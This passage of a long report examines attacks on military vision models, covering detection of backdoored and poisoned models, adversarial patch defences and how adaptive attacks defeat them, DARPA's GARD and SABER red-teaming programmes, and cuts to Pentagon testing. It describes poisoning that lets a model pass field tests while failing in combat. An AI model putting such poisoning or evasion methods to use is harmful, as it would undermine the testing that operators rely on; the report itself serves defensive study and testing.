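| TRACE, which examines a detector's output | – | 0.924 | 0.939 |

The TRACE figures come from its own developers. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because they are designed for pictures that all show nearly the same object. AutoDetect does only slightly better than PAD on military vehicles, but it runs much faster.

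AutoDetect has a serious weakness with small patches. On COCO, its score drops to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide and 0.53 for those 15 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well, but in their own attack test, the best results at 30 percent poisoning came from patches 10 and 15 pixels wide. Smaller squares help, but they have to match a patch size that the defender doesn't know. The method is also unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature, because nothing in the picture would be odd.

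Poisoned images would also be much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose 100 images in a collection of 100,000 are poisoned, and the program flags 95 percent of them along with 5 percent of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged images would be poisoned, but people would have to check only about 5,000 images instead of 100,000, so the program would be useful as a first filter.

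### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A military that buys a model may never see the images used to train it. TrojAI therefore focused on inspecting finished models. From 2020, its testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted programs to detect which ones had backdoors. The models included image classifiers, object detectors and language models.

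Weight analysis and trigger inversion worked best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer on many images. If a suspiciously small pattern changes the answer on almost every image, someone may have trained the model to respond to it. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, and it can miss triggers that aren't small and local, such as a colour tint over the whole picture.

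In the two rounds on object detectors, trigger inversion reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93. These are good results, but a program this accurate would still raise many false alarms. If the scores it gives to clean and backdoored models follow ordinary bell curves, a program with an AUROC of 0.96 that catches 90 percent of backdoored models also flags about 12 percent of clean ones. Among the roughly two dozen algorithms that Maven's team kept in Ukraine, that would mean about three false alarms even if all of them were clean.

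False alarms are hard to avoid because trigger inversion is essentially the same search that produces an adversarial patch, so it can also find weaknesses in clean models. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, often come from shortcuts in the training data, such as associating cows with grass. Radar networks similarly learned to recognise vehicles by the grass around them. To make planted backdoors easier to distinguish from natural trojans, the testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. Military detectors without such training might set off more false alarms.

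For most rounds, the research teams also had more than a hundred sample models for tuning their programs, an advantage that a military buyer would lack. The programs often overfitted to these samples, and adapting them to another type of model took considerable work. Removing a backdoor from a model without damaging its normal performance remains an unsolved problem.

### Has anyone done this to a military model?

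No one is publicly known to have poisoned a military vision model or planted a backdoor in one. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Scans of models on public sharing sites have not found a coordinated attack on widely used systems either.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that poisoning is no longer hypothetical. The primer's examples are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted, manipulation of Wikipedia and a large image collection, a Russian-linked network of websites, and a research study on drug doses. They show that data anyone can edit is vulnerable, but none involved a military detector.

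The worries about tampering with Maven are also general. In Bloomberg's podcast, Katrina Manson said that someone could change an algorithm's data without anyone knowing, and that an algorithm can be "spoofed" or "poisoned", but she did not say that this had happened to Maven. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Jennifer Swanson, who oversaw software for the US Army, warned that an adversary might target the military's own training data. An alleged breach at Clarifai, an early Maven contractor, is not known to have altered any model.

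The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and if it then made the model miss a launcher, the failure would look like an ordinary error. If the Pentagon found a backdoor, it would have good reasons to keep the discovery secret.

Militaries have a motive to tamper with each other's AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States should consider covertly corrupting its adversaries' AI, and warns that US target recognition faces the same threat. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) also treats data corruption as a possible military strategy.

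Keeping training data classified makes tampering much harder, because outsiders cannot edit the images or see the labels. It does not protect the public models and images that developers may start from. But an attacker who poisons those has to guess which ones the developers will choose, and any backdoor has to survive fine-tuning for classes the attacker may not know.

An insider at a labelling company or a model supplier is a more serious threat, since that person already has access and may know what the detector is for. A successful backdoor would affect every unit that uses the model, while a decoy protects only the launchers near it. But for most armies a plywood decoy launcher is cheaper, and it is also more dependable, because an attacker relying on a backdoor would have to trust that later retraining had not removed it and could test it only by showing the trigger to an enemy drone.

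## Defences against deception and what they cost

Most research on protecting vision models deals with patterns optimised to fool a model, such as a printed patch on a truck's roof, and offers little protection against decoys. Defences against patches also have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy on ordinary images or more computing time.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. For each batch of images, the program first changes the pixels to raise the model's loss, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. With θ standing for the weights, the aim is to

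minimise over θ: the average over all training images of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program approximates a solution in a fixed number of small steps. The model learns to resist the attacks those steps find, but a stronger or different attack may still succeed.

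Each step takes about as much computing as a normal training step. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) used 30 steps per image to train a detector on xView's satellite pictures. One pass through the training set took about 12 hours on ten graphics processors, so the full ten passes took about five days.

The detector also got worse on clean images, where its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 27.2 to 22.2 percent. On images with an adversarial patch 50 pixels wide, mAP rose only from 8.4 to 12.1 percent. If every image matters equally, this trade-off is worthwhile only when more than about 57 percent of images contain such a patch. A commander might reasonably care more about missing one hidden launcher than several trucks, but a detector with an mAP of 12.1 percent on patched images would still be poor at finding hidden launchers.

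Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, probably because it teaches the model not to rely on non-robust features, which help it with ordinary images.

### Hardened models for radar and hyperspectral images

Models that resist attacks well tend to be large, which is a problem for a satellite or a drone. Wickramasinghe and colleagues shrank adversarially trained radar classifiers by removing one channel (the group of weights that computes one feature) at a time. Their program divides the hardware saving from removing each channel by the channel's importance to the model, and removes the channel with the highest result. After each removal, it attacks the model again, and it stops removing channels once accuracy under attack has dropped by more than 5%. A few more rounds of adversarial training follow, and then the program stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32.

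On the MSTAR vehicle pictures, this compression made AlexNet 18 times smaller, from 228 to 12.5 megabytes. Accuracy under attack fell only from 75.4 to 73.1 percent, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 92 percent. On a small programmable chip similar to those built for use in space, the smaller model classified a picture in 0.82 milliseconds, compared with 2.55 for a version with 8-bit weights but no channels removed. Ships were much harder to classify, and even without an attack, both the full and the compressed AlexNet picked the right one of five classes only about 45 percent of the time.

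These attacks changed each pixel by at most 3 percent of the brightness range. A metal corner reflector beside a vehicle adds a much brighter spot, and it is unclear whether a model hardened against faint changes would resist it. A network can also score well on MSTAR by recognising the grass in the background, which may account for some of the robust accuracy.

Adapting adversarial training to a particular sensor can make the training less effective. Hyperspectral cameras record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for every pixel, which helps to tell materials apart. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested RSAT, a specialised method that other researchers had designed for radar and ordinary overhead pictures. RSAT trains the model on clean pictures first, and then on clean and attacked versions together. The table shows accuracy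 on pictures of two places, with and without AutoAttack, a demanding standard set of attacks.

| Pictures | Method | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | Standard adversarial training | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Pavia | RSAT | 86.8% | 25.2% |
| Houston | Standard adversarial training | 92.5% | 27.5% |
| Houston | RSAT | 95.8% | 3.6% |

A buyer who compared only the scores on clean images from the Houston dataset would have picked the model that was far weaker under attack. On Pavia, most of the loss of robustness came from the extra training on clean images, which alone cut accuracy under AutoAttack to 30.6 percent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think this training makes the model too confident in features that an attacker can easily change.

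Standard adversarial training had its own weakness, because the model's errors were concentrated in one class. In the Pavia images, it mistook many kinds of ground, especially bare soil, for meadow. The classes were types of land cover, so the results provide little direct evidence about vehicles, but a military model with the same fault might label most of the things it got wrong as the most common kind of truck.

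### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Another approach cleans the picture before it reaches the detector, so the detector doesn't need to be retrained. A filter looks for the patch and paints it black.

Jedi, a filter from 2023, searches images for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. An autoencoder then fills in the likely outline of the patch. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi detects about 90 percent of patches on average. But a busy hedge or a pile of rubble also has high entropy. The user also has to set the entropy threshold using examples of clean pictures and patches.

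Liu and colleagues trained a network to mark patches instead. They showed it 55,000 attacked pictures, then trained it further on patches optimised to escape it. The network's outline of a patch may have gaps, so a final step covers every square that nearly matches the outline. If the outline is close enough to the truth, this step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. Their method, SAC, raised the detector's mAP on xView pictures with a 100-pixel patch from 5.3 to 23.2 percent, and did not lower it on clean pictures. The evidence for printed patches is thinner. In a set of 138 photographs, SAC cut the attack's success rate from 7.97 to 2.17 percent, or from 11 photographs to 3.

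SAC was trained to recognise noisy patches, and it failed on patches that resemble ordinary pictures. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six of these on pictures of pedestrians, and SAC located fewer than 2 percent of the copies of five of them. Across all the paper's tests, Jedi located between 9 and 41 percent of patches, far below the 90 percent in the survey. The gap may come partly from the pictures, which included tiny patches on distant people, and partly from the settings.

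PAD tries to avoid assumptions about a patch's appearance. It measures how much each small window of the picture reveals about its neighbours, using mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about window A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once window B is known. Knowing one piece of road greatly reduces the uncertainty about the next piece, but barely reduces it for a patch lying on the road. PAD also re-saves the picture at several levels of JPEG compression, because an area from another source tends to change by a different amount than the rest of the picture. It combines the two measures, matches the suspicious areas to the outlines of objects in the picture, and blacks out those objects.

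PAD located 31 to 81 percent of the natural-looking patches. Its compression test should work best on patches pasted into an image file. Jing and colleagues expect the compression clue to be weaker when a camera photographs a printed patch, because the patch and the road then go through the same lens and the same compression.

All of these filters could also black out something real. A camouflage net or a brightly painted container might look like a patch, and an enemy could try to exploit this by covering a launcher with a pattern that makes the filter remove both. It would be safer to treat each blacked-out area as an alarm and have an analyst look at the picture, since a printed patch in the middle of a desert is suspicious.

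### A guarantee, for one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defence against patches that hide objects. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. If the whole patch lies on one side of a line, the detector gets at least one picture without the patch. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all these runs with those from the full picture.

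To certify an object, a tester checks every position the patch could take. For each position, at least one partly blacked-out copy of the picture must cover the whole patch and still let the detector produce a good enough box for the object. If this is true for every position, no patch of that size can hide the object, whatever its pattern, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. In the main tests, however, certification guaranteed only a box with the right label that overlapped some part of the object.

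The table shows the share of objects in everyday photographs that the defence could certify when the detector was set to find 80 percent of objects in clean pictures.

| Position of the patch | One patch (1% of the picture) | Two patches (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 5.1% |

The bottom row matters most for a vehicle with a sheet on its roof. Larger patches lower the figure in that row further, because they cover more of the object, but they make little difference elsewhere in the picture. The two-patch figures are also optimistic, and not fully proven, because there were too many pairs of positions to test and Xiang and colleagues checked only a sample of them on 200 pictures.

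When Jing and colleagues put a patch on every pedestrian, ObjectSeeker often did no better than an undefended detector. A convoy with a printed patch on each truck would cause the same problem. ObjectSeeker also doesn't defend against patches that create false detections.

Small vehicles are an even bigger problem. In a frame 1,280 pixels wide, the vertical lines are about 40 pixels apart. The example truck is 16 pixels long in a wide view and usually falls between two lines. Any mask that removes a patch on its roof then removes the whole truck, leaving nothing to detect. Cropping the frame more tightly would help, but it would produce more crops to process.

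This defence already requires a lot of computation. It runs the detector 121 times on each picture, so the 100,000 tiles that cover a thousand square kilometres of satellite imagery would need about 12 million runs. Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors and other speed-ups would let it process 25 everyday photographs a second. That much hardware might be acceptable in a data centre, but not on a small drone.

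Randomised smoothing is slower still. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the detector on every noisy copy and combines the answers, so that a small change to the original can shift the result only slightly. This takes thousands of runs per frame, and at 30 frames a second even 2,000 would mean 60,000 runs every second. Its guarantee also covers only small changes spread over the whole picture, so it doesn't apply to a patch, which makes large changes in one place.

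### Blacked-out backgrounds and random patches

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the radar method of the same name, presents a defence for aerial pictures that needs no extra runs. It is designed for teams that have only a few hundred labelled pictures from the place where they will use the detector. With so few pictures, conventional adversarial training was unstable and gave bad results.

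The detector is trained in three phases, starting with ordinary pictures. In the second phase, the program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each vehicle. The detector then has to learn to find vehicles without using the background, even when they are partly covered. If trained only on these images, it could learn to label anything that isn't black as a vehicle, so the last phase mixes the original pictures back in. Once trained, the detector works on unmasked images.

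The main test used 843 pictures from a camera looking down on a side street, footage that Du and colleagues had used for their patch attacks. Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on the first 780 and tested it on the other 63. The table gives the average confidence score for the cars. The transfer patch was optimised against the original detector, and the defence-aware patch against the retrained one.

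| Patch on the roof | Original detector | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of the other defences | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Transfer | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The headline gain of 0.32 is the difference between 0.62 and 0.30. The other defences, which included PAD, JPEG compression and randomised smoothing, had an easier test than the table suggests, because the patch they faced was optimised only against the fine-tuned detector underneath them. A patch optimised against the filters as well would probably have lowered their scores. In one example, PAD found a patch and blacked it out, but the detector still missed the car.

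Most of the benefit came from the black backgrounds. Random patches alone raised confidence under the defence-aware attack from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the second phase, with black backgrounds, raised it to 0.59. This fits the radar evidence, in which hiding the ground helped a network recognise vehicles in new scenes.

Wang and colleagues then tried to break their own defence with variations on the attack. Lowering the average score instead of the highest one reduced confidence to 0.52. The strongest variation, which started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch, reduced it to 0.48, just under the usual detection threshold of 0.50. Even at 0.62, the detector would miss some cars, because about a quarter of the scores would be below 0.50 if they follow a bell curve with the reported spread.

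Average confidence also overstates how well the cars were hidden from the undefended detector. Under the defence-aware patch, the ordinary fine-tuned detector gave cars an average confidence of only 0.14, yet its average precision was 0.95. The cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them on this street. Over a wide area with thousands of sheds and rocks, a threshold that low would risk many more false alarms, and ARMOR's higher scores could help a lot there.

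The defence still worked against a printed patch stuck to a real car's roof. Average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.01 for the original detector. All the printed tests used the transfer patch, so nobody has yet tested a printed patch designed to beat ARMOR. With moving toy cars, which appeared blurred, ARMOR scored 0.59 under attack, well ahead of the others. But a detector that relies more on the car itself can have fewer other cues to use when the car looks different, and without a patch ARMOR scored only 0.65 on the toy cars, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

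Most of the cars were filmed by one fixed camera, and the training and test pictures came from the same video. A second dataset, 541 drone pictures of a car park, gave similar results, with a score of 0.71 under the defence-aware patch. Neither dataset tests how well a detector trained in one country finds muddy launchers in another. The method uses only the boxes that labellers have already drawn, so it takes little enough extra work to be worth trying on military pictures.

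### Why the attacker must know the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attack ignores it. Liu and colleagues, whose work was part of DARPA's research programme on such defences, GARD, attacked each method twice. They first optimised a 100-pixel patch against the detector alone, and then against the detector and defence together. The table gives mAP on xView:

| Defence | No patch | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
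|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| JPEG compression | 23.3% | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| Spatial smoothing | 21.8% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| SAC | 27.2% | 23.2% | 22.1% |

In the easier test, JPEG compression looks more than twice as good as adversarial training. Most of that lead disappears once the attacker takes the compression into account.

JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so most small changes to a pixel have no effect, and the attacker can't use the usual calculation to find which way to change the pixels. To get around this, the attacker still compresses the picture but does the calculation as if compression left it unchanged. The result is approximate but usually good enough for the attack to work.

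Many patch defences for image classifiers failed in this way, according to Xiang and colleagues. *PatchBlock* (2026), which describes a lightweight patch filter for small devices, acknowledges that an attacker who adapts to the filter may reduce its protection. SAC did much better against the strongest attack its developers could find, but natural-looking patches later got past it, even though they weren't designed to. A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another, so these tests cannot provide the guarantee that a certificate does.

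Tests of a military defence can reasonably assume that the enemy knows how it works, even if it is secret. An enemy can recover both the model and the filter from a crashed drone, and developers often build on published methods. An enemy can also print a new adversarial sheet faster than a military can replace a defence across a whole fleet. In the field, however, most enemies would probably have to rely on transfer attacks, so results from those attacks are the better guide to ordinary conditions.

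### Several sensors, several models and more time

The system around a detector can also make deception harder. Adding radar helps against printed patterns, as long as the radar model can flag a target on its own. If a single network takes in both camera and radar images but relies mainly on the camera, a printed patch might still suppress the combined result.

The main difficulty is pointing both sensors at the same place at the same time. If a radar satellite passes an hour after the drone, a truck missing from the radar image may simply have driven away.

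An easier defence is to run several models on the same picture. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a patch optimised on YOLOv3 cut a fine-tuned YOLOv3's confidence from 0.96 to 0.36, but reduced the much smaller YOLOv11n's only from 0.66 to 0.55. A second model of a different design might therefore detect targets that the first one misses. It offers less protection when patches also work well on models they weren't made for, as those made for one transformer did in tests on pedestrians. An attacker with copies of both models can also optimise one patch against both.

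Using more models can also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, one model found 90 percent of the launchers with a precision of 31 percent. If a second, equally good model makes its errors independently, and vehicles flagged by either model are counted as launchers, the two together find 99 percent of the launchers. But false flags double to about 200, and precision drops to 20 percent.

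Watching a target for longer helps if the views differ. If a patch hides a truck 90 percent of the time, ten independent views would leave a 35 percent chance of missing it every time. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, because the patch, the light and the angle hardly change between them. Circling the truck or returning in the evening is more useful, since patches tend to fail at steep angles and in light their designer did not plan for.

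Software can also compare a new picture with an old one of the same place. A bright rectangle that was not there yesterday stands out even if no detector classifies it as a truck, and so does a tracked vehicle that vanishes without driving off. Shadows, weather and ordinary traffic cause many harmless changes, so analysts would have more to check. The comparison also works best on objects that stay in place, so it could miss a mobile launcher that parks, fires and leaves between two satellite passes.

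## Testing robustness before and after fielding

Nearly all the published evidence on attacks and defences comes from simulations, laboratories and a few cars in a street or car park. It doesn't show how often an enemy could hide a launcher from a military detector in the field. To learn that, a military would have to let skilled people attack the whole system under realistic conditions, and repeat the test as the system changes. The Pentagon has been building tools for such tests since 2019, but it does not appear to have published results from any of them.

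### GARD and its shared tools

DARPA proposed Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019, when most defences stopped little beyond one particular attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme sought defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of what makes models vulnerable. It also tried to improve how defences were tested. DARPA (2021) explained that existing test methods were few and lacked rigour, and that developers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks until a slightly different attack defeated it.

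In December 2021 DARPA released the programme's tools to the public. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is older than GARD, is a library of code for attacking and defending models. A tester can use it to optimise a patch, poison a training set or try to copy a model. Armory is a testbed that uses the toolbox to test a defence against known attacks in a fixed scenario, so another team can repeat the test or change one part of it.

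APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Researchers can use it to test a defence on real camera images without printing anything. Liu and colleagues tested their patch filter, SAC, on some of these photographs, but the patches fooled the undefended detector so rarely that a good result could have been due to chance.

Google Research added a set of "test dummies", defences with known faults that researchers can practise breaking. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where people come to trust a technique after it survives public attempts to break it. The comparison is limited because outsiders can attack a published defence but not the secret detector that a military combines it with.

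As GARD was winding down in 2024, DARPA's Matt Turek said that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. The state of the art was still limited, though, and natural-looking patches later got past SAC, a defence that came out of GARD. The programme never produced a defence that works against attacks in general, and its testing tools will probably be more useful than its defences. There is no public sign that anyone has used those tools on Maven's models.

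### Attacking whole systems in the field

GARD's tools mostly test a model on a computer. DARPA acknowledges on the page for its next programme, *SABER*, that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

The risks could be smaller than research papers suggest. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on risk, because researchers usually have the model's weights and full control of its input. But that bound may hold only for attacks that use one method at a time. According to Bastian (2025), in *SABER*, nobody had yet combined physical, electronic and cyber attacks with attacks on the model itself.

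SABER, managed by Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is meant to build a red team that may attack any point in a system, from the scene in front of the camera to the database that supplies images for retraining. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". In a combined attack, hackers might steal a model's weights, then colleagues could optimise a patch against those weights and print it on glare-resistant material, while a transmitter interferes with a second sensor.

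In one of DARPA's examples, an intruder poisons the retraining data so that the model does badly in one particular environment "while still performing well on test ranges". A military could then run a field test properly, get a good result and still deploy a compromised model.

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make small helicopter-type drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four rounds lasting at least a week, and the first round uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. The ground vehicle appears to be RACER, an off-road system that DARPA says soldiers used in a mock battle in November 2025.

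The call for proposals does not guarantee the red team passwords, weights or hidden ways in. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the agency will also vary the team's access, from full knowledge of the model to practically none. Comparing the results could be the most valuable part of the programme, since it would show how much protection a military gets from keeping its models secret.

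DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

R = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour, P is 0.8. By the last round, DARPA wants R to be 40 percent above the baseline. With equal weights, and T and C starting at 1, a team could beat that goal by halving T and C, which would raise R by 56 percent even if the vehicle still drove at 16 kilometres an hour. Attacks that are quick and cheap to produce are more dangerous, so the score is reasonable for judging a red team, but a commander would want to see P separately.

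No SABER results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the planned schedule started with the February contract, the vehicle exercise would last until early 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. Many of the results may stay unpublished even then, because the programme is classified Secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

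The results will also apply only partly to Maven. A drone that looks for a target uses the same kind of detector as Maven, but neither exercise involves searching satellite pictures of a whole region. SABER also excludes generative AI. The red team will give developers feedback, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope.

### What to do with a flaw

The Pentagon has an established sequence of tests for ordinary hacking. Testers work out how an enemy could get in, look for weaknesses together with the developers, and finally attack the system as an enemy would. Bastian's 2025 presentation described no working equivalent for AI. The Pentagon also lacked a proving ground where a team could combine physical and digital attacks, and it had no proper guidelines for certifying such a team.

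Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that existing cyber red teams should expand into AI because they already have rules of engagement and experience in imitating realistic enemies. The paper adds that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. A programmer can correct the line of code that let a hacker in, but there is no such line to correct when a detector misses a truck under a printed sheet. Developers can retrain the detector on the sheet's pattern, but the enemy can then optimise a new one. The practical response to a failed test will often be to limit where troops may rely on the detector, or to require confirmation from another sensor.

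### Why a tested model doesn't stay tested

Because a missile's design stays the same across the production line, a commander who sees 19 of 20 missiles work in trials can expect roughly similar results from the rest. Copies of a vision model have identical weights, so testing more copies adds no information. Their performance varies with the scene in front of the sensor and whatever the enemy has done to it. A pattern that fools one copy will fool all the others in the same conditions.

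Models also change much faster than missiles. Suppose testers put printed patterns on a truck and fly a drone over it 59 times in varied conditions, and the detector finds the truck every time. If the flights are independent, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the detector would miss fewer than 5 percent of such trucks. Strictly speaking, that result no longer applies once developers retrain the model. If they retrained it every two weeks, maintaining that confidence would take about 1,500 flights a year for this one kind of target. Even then, the result would cover only the patterns tested, and an enemy will look for others.

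Software can rerun stored tests on each new version, but old attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is. In Wang and colleagues' tests on cars, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to make a detector more resistant to an old patch, but a new patch optimised against the fine-tuned version removed the gain. Testers therefore need to repeat the attacker's optimisation for every version. This takes computing time but no flights, so field trials could be kept for major changes such as a new sensor.

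Testing can continue after fielding. To learn what a detector misses, an army could drive some of its own vehicles, with and without printed patterns, through areas its drones are watching and count how many the detector finds.

Pentagon rules already favour continuous testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines two Pentagon instructions. Instruction 5000.87 calls for a test strategy that covers the software's whole life, and 5000.89 emphasises automated data collection and reusable test scripts. Guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office adds measures specific to AI, including the conditions in which a model works. The paper rates this coverage as explicit, which is encouraging, but the rating is based on documents and doesn't establish which tests Maven's models have been through.

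### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the main independent check on US weapons. It oversees the armed services' tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

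In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of the best systems to troops, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. The cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

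A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table shows authorised civilian posts from that report, and the totals are sums of its figures for each group.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
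| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| All groups | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts describe a larger cut. The letter from Warren and other members of Congress cites a different page of GAO's report for a drop from 126 posts to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100. The higher starting figure may include posts that the table omits. The letter doesn't mention the partial recovery to 45. The cyber assessment group, whose work is probably the closest to AI red-teaming, has regained almost all its posts.

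The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they were now overseeing more programmes, or programmes in areas they didn't know well. A halted support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Maven among the department-wide or Army programmes, unsurprisingly, since the order to make the Maven Smart System a program of record came only in March 2026. A later report might cover it, but the public might not see the findings. According to the letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

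### The case for speed and the case for caution

People who want faster fielding have a good argument for testing earlier, because a flaw is much cheaper to fix during development than after a formal trial at the end. DOT&E itself wants to collect data from company tests and early use, and to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. GAO criticized the cuts but found that they had streamlined some processes. Maven's first drone software also improved quickly once it was in use, which supports early fielding.

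The argument for caution is that quick fielding can mean skipping the test altogether. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route gets new equipment to troops faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110. DOT&E staff worry that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests. They also told GAO that the loss of expertise makes troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the letter's signatories say the Pentagon is not complying.

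Fielding a vision model early is a sensible way to deal with distribution shift. Snow or jungle will confuse a detector whether or not anyone is trying to deceive it, so troops have a chance of discovering the problem and developers can retrain the model. Early fielding is less useful against deception, because an enemy with a pattern that fools the detector has good reason to hide it until a major attack. A red team is the best available substitute for the enemy when testing for deception.

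Such a team need not delay fielding much if it uses software to attack every new version and has people run week-long field trials a few times a year. It need not cost much either. The two known SABER contracts total $7.9 million, about 1 percent of the maximum value of NGA's data-labelling contract.

AI agents will make testing harder. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. But *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that current test methods rely on assumptions about a system's behaviour that hold less well for agents because of how they are designed. If agents act on a detector's output, a decoy that fools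 the detector could affect the options a commander sees. Testers would then have to trace the error through both the detector and the agents. SABER excludes generative AI, so its exercises probably don't cover that combination.

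## Employee protests and company policies on military work

Militaries buy much of their image recognition from companies whose engineers can refuse to work on it. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to leave Project Maven and promise not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply AI for classified military work despite objections from hundreds of employees.

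### What Google supplied

Google joined Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which helped keep its role secret. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), the deal would bring Google $15 million over 18 months. Its sales staff expected that to grow to $250 million a year and linked the work to a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the press might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Another executive suggested that Google announce the deal on its own terms, since the news would get out eventually, but Google never announced it.

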